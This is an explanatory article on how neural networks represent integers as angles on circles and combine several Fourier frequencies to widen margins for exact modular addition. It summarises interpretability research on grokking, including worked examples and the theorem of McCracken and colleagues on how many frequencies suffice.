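# How several frequencies combine to give exact integer arithmetic in neural networks

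## Numbers as angles, and what counts as an exact answer

Neural networks compute with continuous quantities, so any value inside one can be slightly too high or too low, and nothing forces it to be a whole number. Integer arithmetic requires exact answers. 15 + 93 is 108, and 107.9 is wrong. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks compute, have found that many networks handle this with periodic functions. Such a network stores an integer as an angle on a circle, usually using several circles whose angles change at different rates as the integer increases. It adds two integers by adding their angles, and its answer is the whole number whose angles best match the result.

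Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out the procedure that a small network had learned for adding on a cycle of 113 numbers (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). Kantamneni and Tegmark found a related procedure in three general-purpose language models with six to eight billion parameters each (*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, 2025).

### Integers on a circle

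Put the integer 0 at some point on a circle and let every further step turn the point by the same amount, so that it comes back to the start after T steps. T is the period. One step is 360/T degrees, or 2π/T in radians, and the integer x sits at the angle 2πx/T, its phase. A network can hold this angle as the two coordinates of the point:

x → (cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T))

Identifying a point on a circle requires both its cosine and its sine. On a circle of period 12, the integers 3 and 9 both have cosine 0, and only the sine (1 for 3, −1 for 9) distinguishes them. A Fourier feature is a pair of directions in a network's activations (the values it computes between input and output) that carry this cosine and sine for one period.

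With T = 10, the integers 3, 13, 23 and 93 all sit at 108°. The angle identifies only a number's last digit, so it can't be used to tell how large the number is.

Frequency is the other way to describe the same turning. A component of frequency k goes round k times over a range of n integers, so its period is n/k. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied the scores that a language model gives to 520 candidate numbers, and on that range the conversion runs as follows:

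| Frequency k | Period 520/k | Turn per integer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 520 | 0.7° |
| 52 | 10 | 36° |
| 104 | 5 | 72° |
| 260 | 2 | 180° |

Low frequency means long period. At frequency 1 all 520 numbers have their own place on the circle, but neighbours nearly touch. At frequency 260 neighbours sit on opposite sides, and the price is that all even numbers share one point and all odd numbers share the other. (Authors attach the word "frequency" variously to k, to k/n and to the turn per step 2πk/n, which differ only by constant factors.)

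A period need not be a whole number. One of the frequencies in the network of Nanda and colleagues was 14 on a range of 113, which gives a period of about 8.07. Adding 1 to an integer turns its point by 44.6°, and eight such steps fall about 3° short of a full circle, so the points for x and x + 8 are close together but don't coincide. Because 113 is prime, no two of the 113 integers share an angle.

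### Addition as rotation

A three-hour meeting that starts at ten o'clock ends at one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) use this example in *The Clock and the Pizza* to illustrate what they call the Clock algorithm. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The angles add up to 390°, which is a full turn plus 30°, or one o'clock. In symbols, 10 + 3 = 1 (mod 12), where "mod 12" means keeping only the remainder after division by 12. Modular addition does the same for any integers a and b and any modulus.

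Adding angles is easy on paper because 2πa/T + 2πb/T = 2π(a+b)/T. The network holds cosines and sines, though, and has to get from those of a and b to those of a + b. Two school identities do it. With A and B for the angles of a and b:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

For the meeting, 10 has cosine 0.5 and sine −0.866, while 3 has cosine 0 and sine 1. The first identity gives 0.866 and the second gives 0.5, which are the coordinates of the point at 30°.

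Both identities multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. Weighted sums alone cannot do that, so the network needs a non-linear step. Zhong and colleagues found that networks differ in which one they use. Some multiply through their attention mechanism. Others average the two points and rely on something like an absolute value, which they call the Pizza algorithm. This variant reaches the same angle for a + b, but its signal is strong for some pairs of inputs and weak for others.

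Ordinary addition fits the same scheme if the modulus is larger than any possible sum, because then no sum wraps round. Two numbers from 0 to 99 add up to at most 198, so addition mod 199 or higher always gives the ordinary sum. Zhou and colleagues describe their task this way. Their model adds numbers up to 260, and they treat the component of period 520 as a "mod 520" problem with 520 possible answers. (Strictly, 260 + 260 wraps round to 0, so covering every sum takes a modulus of 521.) A large enough modulus always exists in principle, but with this many answers on the circle, neighbouring ones are only about 0.7° apart and hard to distinguish.

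### The training task and the parts of a network

Most of the detailed evidence comes from one small task, in which a network receives two numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1 and must output (a + b) mod p. Nanda and colleagues used p = 113 and a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind today's language models. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. At first the network got the training pairs right and the others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking.

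Each number enters this network as a list of 113 entries, with a single 1 and the rest 0. The input doesn't encode that 5 is next to 6, so any circular arrangement of the numbers inside the network must come from training. The late success on unseen pairs also shows that the network is not just looking sums up. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, explains that a lookup table is unnecessary because a small set of shared waves can represent all the sums without a separate entry for each pair. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) mostly train on every pair, with p = 23 and no held-out test set, because training is then more stable and the result easier to interpret. A network trained this way can't show whether it would generalize to new sums, but its weights still show the mechanism.

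Inside a transformer, the embedding is a table of learned vectors, one per symbol. Attention moves information between positions in the input, so information about a and b can be brought together at one position. Each neuron in the MLP, or multilayer perceptron, computes a weighted sum at that position and applies a simple non-linear function to it, often one that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Attention and the MLP both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, and a final matrix of weights turns that total into one score, or logit, per candidate answer.

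Nanda and colleagues found the angles in the embedding and the products from the trigonometric identities in the MLP. At frequency 14, one combination of MLP activations was 44.6 cos A cos B − 43.6 sin A sin B. The identity for cos(A + B) requires equal coefficients, and these are nearly equal. A single cosine of the summed angle accounted for 93% of the variation in that combination, and for 93% to 98% in the other nine they checked. The network therefore does use trigonometry, but only approximately. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same kind of product terms in a model that takes two images standing for a and b and generates an image standing for the sum.

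This research often uses two tools, probes and ablation, which support claims of different strength. A probe is a small model trained to predict some property, such as the last digit of a number, from a network's activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. Ablation tests for use by replacing a component's activations with reference values, such as zero or an average, and checking how the output changes. If erasing the period-10 feature makes the network get last digits wrong, the network was relying on that feature. An unchanged output is inconclusive, since a second copy of the information may have taken over.

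### Reading off the answer

Once the network has the cosine and sine of the summed angle, it still has to name an integer. It does so by scoring all the candidates. On a circle of period T, candidate c gets the score

cos(2π(a + b − c)/T)

and the candidate with the highest score wins. Geometrically, this compares the point for a + b with the point for c. The score is 1 where the two coincide and falls as they move apart. For 10 + 3 on the clock face, candidate 1 scores 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 score 0.87, candidates 3 and 11 score 0.5, and candidate 7, directly opposite, scores −1.

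The comparison takes a network little computation. The same kind of identity splits the score into cos(2π(a+b)/T) · cos(2πc/T) + sin(2π(a+b)/T) · sin(2πc/T). The network has already computed the factors with a + b, and the factors with c are constants that can be stored in the last weight matrix, where researchers do find them. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes it as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition that the output weights lie on a circle, as the embeddings do.

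A cosine peaks once every period T, so candidates that differ by a multiple of T get the same score. With T = 10 and candidates from 0 to 519, if the correct sum is 108, all 52 candidates that end in 8 get a perfect score. Trained networks therefore add these scores over several frequencies, and *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) restates the computation in this form.

### Exactness and margin

Choosing the highest score gives exactly the right integer even if all the scores are somewhat off, as long as the correct candidate still scores highest. How much error this can tolerate depends on the margin, which *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) defines for a single input as the score of the correct answer minus the highest score among the wrong ones. On the clock face the margin is 1 − 0.866, or about 0.134.

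Noise here means the most by which errors can shift the difference between two scores. If every score on the clock can be wrong by 0.06 up or down, a difference can shift by 0.12, and the right hour still has the highest score. If the error can reach 0.07, the difference can shift by 0.14, and a neighbouring hour may score higher. Only the size of the margin relative to the noise matters, so multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't help, because it multiplies both the margin and the noise already in the scores by ten.

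A system of continuous quantities is exact if the correct integer scores highest for every input in its range, by a margin larger than the noise. Its individual units can still be inaccurate. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) studies a simple network whose weights are cosines with random phases and whose modulus P is an odd prime. Each unit contributes a value between −2 and 2 that depends heavily on its random phases, but the paper proves that the probability of the network predicting (a + b) mod P tends to 1 as the number of units grows. This guarantee is only probabilistic at any finite size, but for a small modulus such as 113, one can test all 12,769 input pairs directly.

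The hardest part of the definition to satisfy is that it must hold for every input. In the Pizza variant of Zhong and colleagues, the score is multiplied by an extra factor that depends on the difference between a and b. On a clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, so the average of the two points is the centre of the circle, the factor is zero and all twelve candidates tie. Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, and because 59 is odd, no two points are exactly opposite. Even so, the factor drops to about 0.03 for the worst pairs, and the margin drops with it. A network of this kind could therefore have high average accuracy and still fail on a predictable set of sums.

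High accuracy is a weaker property for the same reason. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. Even the best model missed about 200 sums, so none was exact on that range. After Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL further on addition, it reached 99.74% on sums it had not seen, so it was not exact either.

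An approximate answer is close to the right number but not equal to it. Zhou and colleagues read out the predictions of GPT-2-XL partway through its 48 layers and found that between layers 20 and 30 the model was seldom right but often within 10 of the right number. For 15 + 93, an intermediate guess of 104 is useful because it rules out most of the candidates, but as a final output it is wrong, however close it is to 108.

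By this standard, a single circle can be exact in principle. If its period is longer than the largest sum, only the correct integer gets the top score. But on a scale from −1 to 1, the margin at frequency 1 is just 0.0015 with 113 candidates and 0.00007 with 520. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) note that networks can learn solutions with only one frequency but rarely do, which they attribute to the poor margins.

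## How several frequencies single out the correct answer

With a prime modulus, the correct answer scores highest at every frequency, but always by the same small margin. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens that margin. With a modulus of 113, five suitable frequencies increase it from 0.0015 to 2.4.

### The margin of a single frequency

For a prime modulus p, a candidate d steps from the correct answer has a score of cos(2πkd/p) at frequency k. This score depends only on the remainder when k × d is divided by p. A wrong candidate scores highest when the remainder is 1 or p − 1, because its point on the circle is then 360/p degrees from the correct one, the smallest possible gap.

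Some wrong candidate always reaches this gap. As d runs from 1 to p − 1, the products k × d leave every remainder from 1 to p − 1 exactly once, because p is prime and shares no factor with k. One of them must leave the remainder 1. The runner-up therefore scores cos(2π/p) at every frequency, and the margin is

1 − cos(2π/p)

For p = 113, this margin is about 0.0015. It is the same for all 56 distinct frequencies (k and 113 − k give the same cosine).

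The frequency does decide which wrong candidates come second. At frequency 1 they are the direct neighbours of the correct answer. At frequency 14 they are 8 steps away, since 14 × 8 = 112, one short of 113. At frequency 52 they are 50 steps away, since 52 × 50 = 2,600, which is 23 × 113 + 1. (McCracken and colleagues call a group of integers that nearly coincide on one circle an approximate coset.)

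A candidate that comes second at one frequency can do much worse at another. The candidate 8 steps from the correct answer scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.99 at frequency 35, while the correct answer scores 1 at both. If a network adds these scores, the correct answer gets the highest total because it scores 1 at every frequency, while each wrong answer has a mixture of high and low scores. This is called constructive interference, where several waves peak at the same place, so their sum is largest there.

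### A worked example with 13 integers

With p = 13, one step at frequency 1 is 27.7°, and there are six different frequencies. Candidates at the same distance on either side of the correct answer get the same score, so six distances cover all twelve wrong answers. The table gives the scores for four single frequencies and three sums. The last column also includes frequencies 5 and 6.

| Distance from the answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | 1 + 2 + 3 | 1 + 3 + 4 | All six |
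|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.12 | −0.35 | 1.57 | 0.65 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 0.57 | −0.35 | −0.97 | −0.75 | −0.76 | −1.15 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.97 | −0.35 | 0.89 | −1.21 | 0.65 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.35 | −0.75 | 0.89 | 0.12 | −0.22 | 0.65 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.75 | 0.12 | 0.57 | −0.97 | −0.06 | −1.15 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.97 | 0.89 | −0.75 | 0.57 | −0.83 | −1.15 | −0.50 |
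| **Margin** | **0.11** | **0.11** | **0.11** | **0.11** | **1.43** | **2.35** | **6.50** |

The single-frequency columns contain the same six wrong scores, each in a different order. The score of 0.89, which limits the margin, occurs at distance 1 for frequency 1, distance 6 for frequency 2, distance 4 for frequency 3 and distance 3 for frequency 4.

Part of the growth in the bottom row comes from adding more terms. Dividing each margin by the number of frequencies removes that effect and leaves 0.11 for one frequency; 0.48 for frequencies 1, 2 and 3; 0.78 for frequencies 1, 3 and 4; and 1.08 for all six. So most of the improvement is real, and the choice of frequencies matters as well as their number.

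### Why all frequencies together leave every wrong answer at −1/2

The last column of the table is an instance of an exact identity that He and colleagues use in their proof about trained networks. For an odd prime p, the sum of cos(2πkd/p) over k = 1, 2, …, (p − 1)/2 is (p − 1)/2 when the distance d is 0 and −1/2 for every other distance.

The reason is that the angles 2πkd/p for a wrong candidate at distance d, with k running from 0 to p − 1, give p evenly spaced points around the circle. They are evenly spaced because the products k × d leave each remainder once when divided by p. Rotating the points by one step maps the set onto itself, so their vector sum doesn't change. Only the zero vector is unchanged by such a rotation, so the points' horizontal coordinates, the cosines, add up to 0. The cosine for k = 0 is 1, so the other p − 1 cosines add up to −1. The cosines for k and p − k are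 equal, so taking one from each pair gives a sum of −1/2.

When p = 13, the correct answer scores 6 and every wrong answer scores −1/2, so the margin is 6.5. In general, the margin is p/2.

A similar balance limits the margin for a smaller set of frequencies. At any one frequency, the scores of all 13 candidates add up to 0. The correct answer scores 1, so the twelve wrong answers add up to −1. With three frequencies, the correct answer scores 3 and the wrong ones add up to −3, an average of −0.25 each. The runner-up can't score below that average, so no three frequencies can have a margin above 3.25. Frequencies 1, 3 and 4 have a margin of 2.35, while frequencies 1, 2 and 3 have only 1.43 because the total is shared less evenly among the wrong answers.

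### Why some frequencies combine better than others

Adjacent low frequencies are poor at ruling out wrong answers close to the correct one. At distance 1 from the correct answer, the angles for frequencies 1, 2 and 3 are 28°, 55° and 83°. All three are below 90°, so all three frequencies add to the wrong answer's score. With frequencies 1, 3 and 4, the angles are 28°, 83° and 111°, and frequency 4 lowers the score because its angle is above 90°.

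The set 1, 3, 4 is also symmetric under multiplication by 3, which turns 1 into 3, 3 into 9 (which has the same cosines as 4, because 9 = 13 − 4) and 4 into 12 (which has the same cosines as 1). The wrong answers at distances 1, 3 and 4 therefore tie at 0.65. Of the 20 ways to pick three of the six frequencies, this set and its counterpart 2, 5, 6 have the largest margin. The set 1, 2, 3 is among those with the smallest margin.

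A wide margin requires the angles at each wrong answer to be spread out, and spacing the frequencies evenly does not guarantee this. Frequencies 2, 4 and 6 are evenly spaced, but their margin is also 1.43. They are 1, 2 and 3 multiplied by 2, which only moves the strong wrong answer from distance 1 to distance 6. The full set of frequencies, counted with their mirror images, spreads the angles evenly around the circle at every wrong answer, except for a gap at angle zero, so no wrong answer scores higher than the others.

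### How neurons produce the cosines

A network still has to compute these scores from a and b. The clearest account of how it can do this comes from the two-layer network that He and colleagues study. Each neuron in that network has one input weight for every possible number. The neuron adds its weights for a and b, applies a non-linear function to the sum, and multiplies the result by a separate output weight for each candidate c.

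In the trained network, both sets of weights are waves with the same frequency. Write ω for the turn per integer, 2πk/p. Up to scale, the weights of one neuron are

input weight for a: cos(ωa + φ)

output weight for c: cos(ωc + 2φ)

where φ is an offset, the neuron's own phase. The output wave has exactly twice the offset of the input wave, and the algebra shows what the doubling is for. He and colleagues do it for neurons that square their input, which is simpler than the usual ReLU function (which replaces negative values with zero). The squared total is

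(cos(ωa + φ) + cos(ωb + φ))² = 2cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · (1 + cos(ω(a + b) + 2φ))

The first factor is the same for all neurons of this frequency. The second is largest when ω(a + b) equals −2φ, which is also the angle at which the output wave peaks. So each neuron adds a wave to the scores that is always centred on the same position, and the inputs only determine its height, which is greatest when a + b falls at the centre.

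On its own, such a neuron is a poor adder, because its output peaks at the same place whatever the inputs are. Multiplying the activation by the output weight shows what it contributes to candidate c:

cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · [cos(ω(a + b − c)) + 2cos(ωc + 2φ) + cos(ω(a + b + c) + 4φ)]

Only the first term in the square brackets is useful. The second is twice as large and doesn't depend on a + b. But both unwanted terms contain φ and the useful one doesn't, so changing a neuron's phase changes only the unwanted terms. If the neurons' phases are evenly spread, these terms cancel exactly in the sum. With squared activations, three neurons with phases of 0°, 120° and 240° are enough.

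After the cancellation, the average contribution per neuron is cos²(ω(a − b)/2) · cos(ω(a + b − c)). The first factor is the square of the one that makes the Pizza algorithm weak for some pairs. Expanding the product gives

½cos(ω(a + b − c)) + ¼cos(ω(2a − c)) + ¼cos(ω(2b − c))

The wanted cosine peaks at a + b and has weight 1/2. Two unwanted cosines remain, which peak at 2a and 2b and have weight 1/4 each. Neither contains φ, so no choice of phases can remove them.

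### The flawed indicator function

If every frequency is present with equal strength, the identity for the full set applies to each of these three cosines. The average score of candidate c is then −1/2, plus p/4 if c is the correct answer, plus p/8 if c equals 2a, plus p/8 if c equals 2b (all mod p). He and colleagues call this a flawed indicator function. An ideal indicator function would be 1 at the correct answer and 0 everywhere else, but this one also has smaller peaks at 2a and 2b.

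For p = 13, a = 3 and b = 5, the correct answer 8 scores 2.75. Candidates 6 and 10 score 1.125, and the other ten score −0.5. The margin between 8 and the next-highest candidates is 1.625, or p/8, and would be twice as large without the false peaks at 6 and 10. If a and b are equal, all three peaks fall on the same candidate and the margin rises to p/2.

The margin is p/8 for every pair of different inputs. If the factor cos²(ω(a − b)/2) is close to zero for a pair at one frequency, it is larger at others, and its sum over the full set of frequencies is (p − 2)/4 for every pair with a ≠ b. Combining frequencies therefore prevents any input pair from having a weak signal overall, and it also suppresses wrong answers that score highly at a single frequency.

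He and colleagues tested how closely training approaches this ideal. Their main network has 512 ReLU neurons and learns addition mod 23 from all 529 pairs. After training, each neuron had a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11. Within each frequency the phases were close to uniform, and the weights of different neurons had nearly the same size. He and colleagues describe the result as majority voting, in which each neuron's output is biased towards its own position and the biases cancel in the total. Their proof assumes exact balance, with the same number of neurons at each frequency and perfect cancellation of phases. The trained network meets these conditions only approximately, but it adds every pair correctly.

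The proof also assumes squared activations, while the network trained with ReLU. To test whether this difference matters, He and colleagues replaced ReLU in the finished network without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100% with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power, but fell to about 4% with x or x³, the same as random guessing among 23 candidates. ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x part cancels across the phases. The output therefore depends on the |x| part, which is symmetric around zero, like the square.

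### How training arrives at many frequencies

The task does not determine which frequency each neuron learns. He and colleagues trace this to the random starting weights, which contain a little of every frequency. During training, all these components grow, but at different rates. A component grows fastest if it starts large and its output phase is already close to twice its input phase. It outgrows the others until the neuron effectively has one frequency. Because the starting weights are random, different neurons end up with different frequencies. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

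The follow-up paper *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version. It covers any finite Abelian group (a system with a single operation in which the order of the two inputs doesn't matter, such as modular addition) as long as no frequency is its own mirror image, which is always true for an odd modulus. In the limit of very many neurons, random starting weights make all frequencies equally common and the phases uniformly distributed. The resulting scores have the same flaw, with peaks in the ratio 2:1:1 at a + b, 2a and 2b. The proof relies on squared activations and on an approximation of the training process that holds while the scores are still small.

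### How much the missing frequencies matter

He and colleagues also tested the effect of using fewer frequencies. They built networks for p = 23 with the idealized weights, each with 128 neurons and the same weight scale, and varied how many frequencies the neurons shared. They converted the scores into probabilities and measured the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged over all inputs. Uniform guessing among 23 candidates gives a loss of 3.14, and complete certainty in the correct answer gives 0.

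| Number of frequencies | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 (all) | 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

A loss of 1.64 corresponds to a typical probability of 19% for the correct answer, a loss of 0.60 to 55%, and a loss of 0.029 to 97%. The loss of 0.029 is also a check on the theory, which predicts a far smaller value. With about 11.6 neurons per frequency, the flawed indicator predicts a margin of 11.6 × 23/8, or about 33, and hence a loss of roughly 6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

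These averages cover all possible sets of the given size, and the loss varies a lot between sets. The standard deviation is about half the average with four frequencies and more than three times the average with eight, so with eight, a few unfavourable sets must account for most of the loss. This variation is consistent with the example with 13 integers, where the margin for three frequencies ranged from 1.43 to 2.35.

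In a second experiment, the networks kept all 11 frequencies but had phases from only part of the circle. With phases between 0° and 72°, the loss was 4.82, worse than guessing. It fell to 0.002 for phases up to 144° and to 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ for phases up to 216°, then rose to 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ for phases up to 288°. The loss rose because the largest unwanted term contains 2φ. Averaging over phases spread evenly across 216° leaves 16% of that term, while averaging across 288° leaves 19%. The term disappears completely only when the phases cover the full circle or exactly half of it.

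Both experiments hold the number of neurons and the weight scale fixed, so they measure efficiency and don't show that a network needs every frequency. As long as the correct answer scores highest, a network with fewer frequencies can lower its loss by increasing its weights. According to McCracken and colleagues, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

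### Five frequencies out of 56

The network that first made this mechanism widely known uses only a few of the 56 possible frequencies. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which splits a function into waves of different frequencies, to the weights of their transformer for addition mod 113. Only six frequencies had substantial weight in the embedding, and the later parts of the network used only five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these five the key frequencies.

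The runner-up candidates of these five frequencies lie 8, 42, 11, 35 and 50 steps from the correct answer. If all five frequencies have equal weight, those candidates score between 0.1 and 1.5, while the correct answer scores 5. The strongest wrong answer scores 2.59, which leaves a margin of 2.41. It lies 16 steps away and is not the runner-up for any single frequency, but frequencies 14, 35 and 42 are all within 20° of their peaks there. The weights in the actual network are not quite equal, so its margins will differ somewhat.

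Several measurements support the claim that the network works this way. The matrix that turns the MLP neurons' activations into scores has 113 rows, one for each candidate, and could contain any pattern. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt it from just ten waves, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, with a remainder of less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. They then approximated the scores as a weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(ω(a + b − c)), which accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores over all inputs and candidates.

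Performance dropped to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies, and improved slightly when they removed all the others instead. Replacing the network's scores with the five-cosine sum also improved the test loss, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The 5% of variation that the cosines miss therefore seems to be mostly noise, at least for determining the answer.

The newer paper *Grokking Can Be Steered* found something similar on a different architecture. Its networks have two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and learn addition mod 31. In one version, the training rule gives every neuron in the first hidden layer a learning signal of the same size. This spreads the computation across the equivalent of about 254 neurons instead of about 154, while the margin changes by no more than a few percent. Accuracy on unseen pairs drops from 99.8% to 97.6%. Yet a trigonometric function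 fitted to the scores of either network gets every unseen pair right, so the errors come from the network's deviations from a clean sum of cosines.

Nanda and colleagues also tracked two losses during training, one with only the key frequencies kept and one with only those frequencies removed. Both changed steadily well before test accuracy suddenly jumped. The network first memorized its training pairs, then gradually built up the waves, and finally lost the memorized part under weight decay, a training rule that shrinks all weights. Test accuracy jumped during this last stage, when the combination of frequencies was already in place.

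Later work qualifies the original account in two respects. Nanda and colleagues wrote that the waves interfere destructively at every wrong answer and leave it with a small score. That would be true with all 56 frequencies, but with five, the runner-up can keep about half the score of the correct answer. The network only needs the correct answer to lead by a large enough margin. Nanda and colleagues also showed which waves enter and leave the MLP, but they didn't explain how its neurons turn the input waves into the output waves.

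### How ReLU neurons approximate the same sum

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explain a closely related network, a one-layer transformer for addition mod 59 with 512 ReLU neurons. Unlike the network of Nanda and colleagues, it has constant attention that always gives equal weight to a and b, so all the multiplication has to happen in the neurons. The key frequencies in their main example are 12, 18, 21 and 22.

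As in the network of He and colleagues, each neuron has one main frequency, and its output phase is twice its input phase. Yip and colleagues start from the case of infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases. The sum over neurons then becomes an integral over φ, and for ReLU this integral can be solved exactly:

∫ ReLU[cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔cos(ω(a + b − c))

where φ runs once around the circle. The result is the cosine score that the network needs. A real network has finitely many neurons, and each one acts like a thin rectangle under the curve, with its phase giving the position and its weights the width. Adding up rectangles is the standard way to estimate an integral numerically. For the four key frequencies the estimate is off by between 3% and 5%.

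Yip and colleagues also derived an upper limit on this error from the weights, without running the network on all its inputs. The limit is loose, between 48% and 70%, but any limit below 100% means that the explanation captures something about the neurons that holds for every input. They repeated the analysis on 151 networks with different random seeds, most of which had three to five key frequencies. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had matching input and output frequencies. The measured error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies in those 100 networks.

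The integral leaves out the factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, which multiplies the scores at each frequency and is the familiar weakness of the Pizza algorithm. This factor is not clearly visible in the network's scores, although according to the explanation so far it should be. Yip and colleagues found that plain cosines account for 98% of the variation in the scores, while cosines multiplied by the factor account for 86%.

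The neurons' smaller components explain the discrepancy. About 84% of neurons in the larger sample have a second input wave at twice their main frequency. In the main example, neurons with frequency 12 also have a small component at frequency 24. This extra wave adds a term proportional to −cos(ω(a − b)) · cos(ω(a + b − c)), which changes the strength of the signal on the existing circle without adding another circle on which to compare candidates. When the inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle, the main signal vanishes and cos(ω(a − b)) is −1, so the extra term raises the score of the correct answer. When a and b are equal, the main signal is strongest and the extra term reduces it.

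Even a moderate correction has a large effect. If the extra term has a weight of 0.42 relative to the main signal, the combined factor stays between 0.42 and 0.72 for all pairs, whereas the uncorrected factor ranges from 0 to 1. In the network for p = 23, the 11 frequencies compensate for one another's weak pairs. A network with only a few frequencies can't rely on this, but the doubled frequencies strengthen the weak pairs within each circle.

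## How many frequencies are enough

Five of the 56 available frequencies are enough for a modulus of 113. For a modulus of 10,000, about nine of the 5,000 available would be enough. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, because each additional frequency lowers the scores of most of the wrong answers that still score highly at all the others.

### Why the number grows so slowly

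When the modulus n is prime, a given wrong answer's angle from the peak at a random frequency is equally likely to be any of the n − 1 non-zero multiples of 360/n degrees. The wrong answer therefore lies within 30° of the peak, where it scores at least 0.87, at about one frequency in six. The chance that it does so at both of two random frequencies is about 1 in 36, and at all of six about 1 in 46,656.

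With 113 candidates, there are 112 wrong answers, which form 56 pairs with equal scores. The expected number of pairs that stay within 30° of the peak at all six frequencies is 56/46,656, or about 0.001. A modulus six times as large would have about six times as many wrong answers, and adding one more frequency would keep the expected number about the same.

Choosing the frequencies carefully can't avoid this growth. Suppose the correct answer should lead every wrong answer by at least 0.1 per frequency. If we divide each circle into 14 equal sectors of 25.7°, m circles give 14^m combinations of sectors. When n is larger than 14^m, two of the n integers must share a sector on every circle. A wrong answer that differs from the correct one by the difference between those two integers then lies within 25.7° of the peak at every frequency, so it scores above 0.9m, too close to the correct answer's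 score of m. Meeting the target therefore requires at least ln n / ln 14 frequencies, which means 2 for n = 113 and 4 for n = 10,000.

### The theorem of McCracken and colleagues

McCracken and colleagues estimate how many random frequencies suffice. They model the score of candidate c as

h(c) = cos(2πf₁(a + b − c)/n) + … + cos(2πfₘ(a + b − c)/n)

where f₁, …, fₘ are the frequencies. The correct answer scores m. Their Theorem 4.7 states that if

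m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then, with probability at least ρ, the correct answer leads every wrong answer by more than δm. The symbols are:

- n, the modulus, which is also the number of candidate answers
- m, the number of frequencies
- δ, the required margin per frequency, between 0 and 1
- ρ, the required probability of success, between 0 and 1

For n = 113, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the numerator is 9.45 + 3.22 = 12.67 and the denominator is 2.45. The quotient is 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. For n = 10,000, the quotient is 8.8, so nine are enough. The table compares these values with the minimum from the sector argument.

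| Modulus n | Available frequencies | Minimum for any set | Enough for a random set (ρ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 56 | 2 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 3 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 4 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 6 | 13 |

The probability ρ refers to the choice of frequencies, not to the sums. The scores depend only on a + b − c, so a set of frequencies that works for one pair of inputs works for all of them. If a set misses the target, the correct answer still scores highest when the modulus is prime and there is no noise, but by a smaller margin.

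### How the proof works

The proof turns the question about waves into one about distances. For a wrong answer at distance d, let x₁ be how far f₁d/n is from the nearest whole number, and define x₂, …, xₘ in the same way for the other frequencies. Each x is the fraction of a turn that separates the wrong answer from the peak of one wave. Near the peak, cos(2πx) is approximately 1 − 2π²x², so the correct answer leads by approximately

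2π²(x₁² + x₂² + … + xₘ²)

The sum in brackets is the squared distance of the point (x₁, …, xₘ) from the origin. The lead is therefore too small exactly when this point lies inside an m-dimensional ball of radius √(δm/2π²) centered at the origin.

If the frequencies are random, the point is spread roughly evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. The probability of landing in the ball is then simply the ball's volume:

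(δm/2π)^(m/2) / Γ(m/2 + 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For six frequencies and δ = 0.1, this is about 1 in 6,900. The distances d and n − d give the same lead, so there are only about n/2 cases. Multiplying the volume by n/2 gives an upper limit on the probability that any wrong answer comes too close.

The last step replaces the gamma function with a short form of Stirling's approximation, ln Γ(x + 1) ≈ x ln x − x. The limit then simplifies to

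(n/2) · (eδ/π)^(m/2)

Requiring this to be less than 1 − ρ and solving for m gives the theorem. For δ = 0.1, each additional frequency multiplies the probability of failure by 0.29. At n = 113, that probability is 12% with five frequencies, just above the 10% allowed, and 4% with six.

### What the estimate assumes

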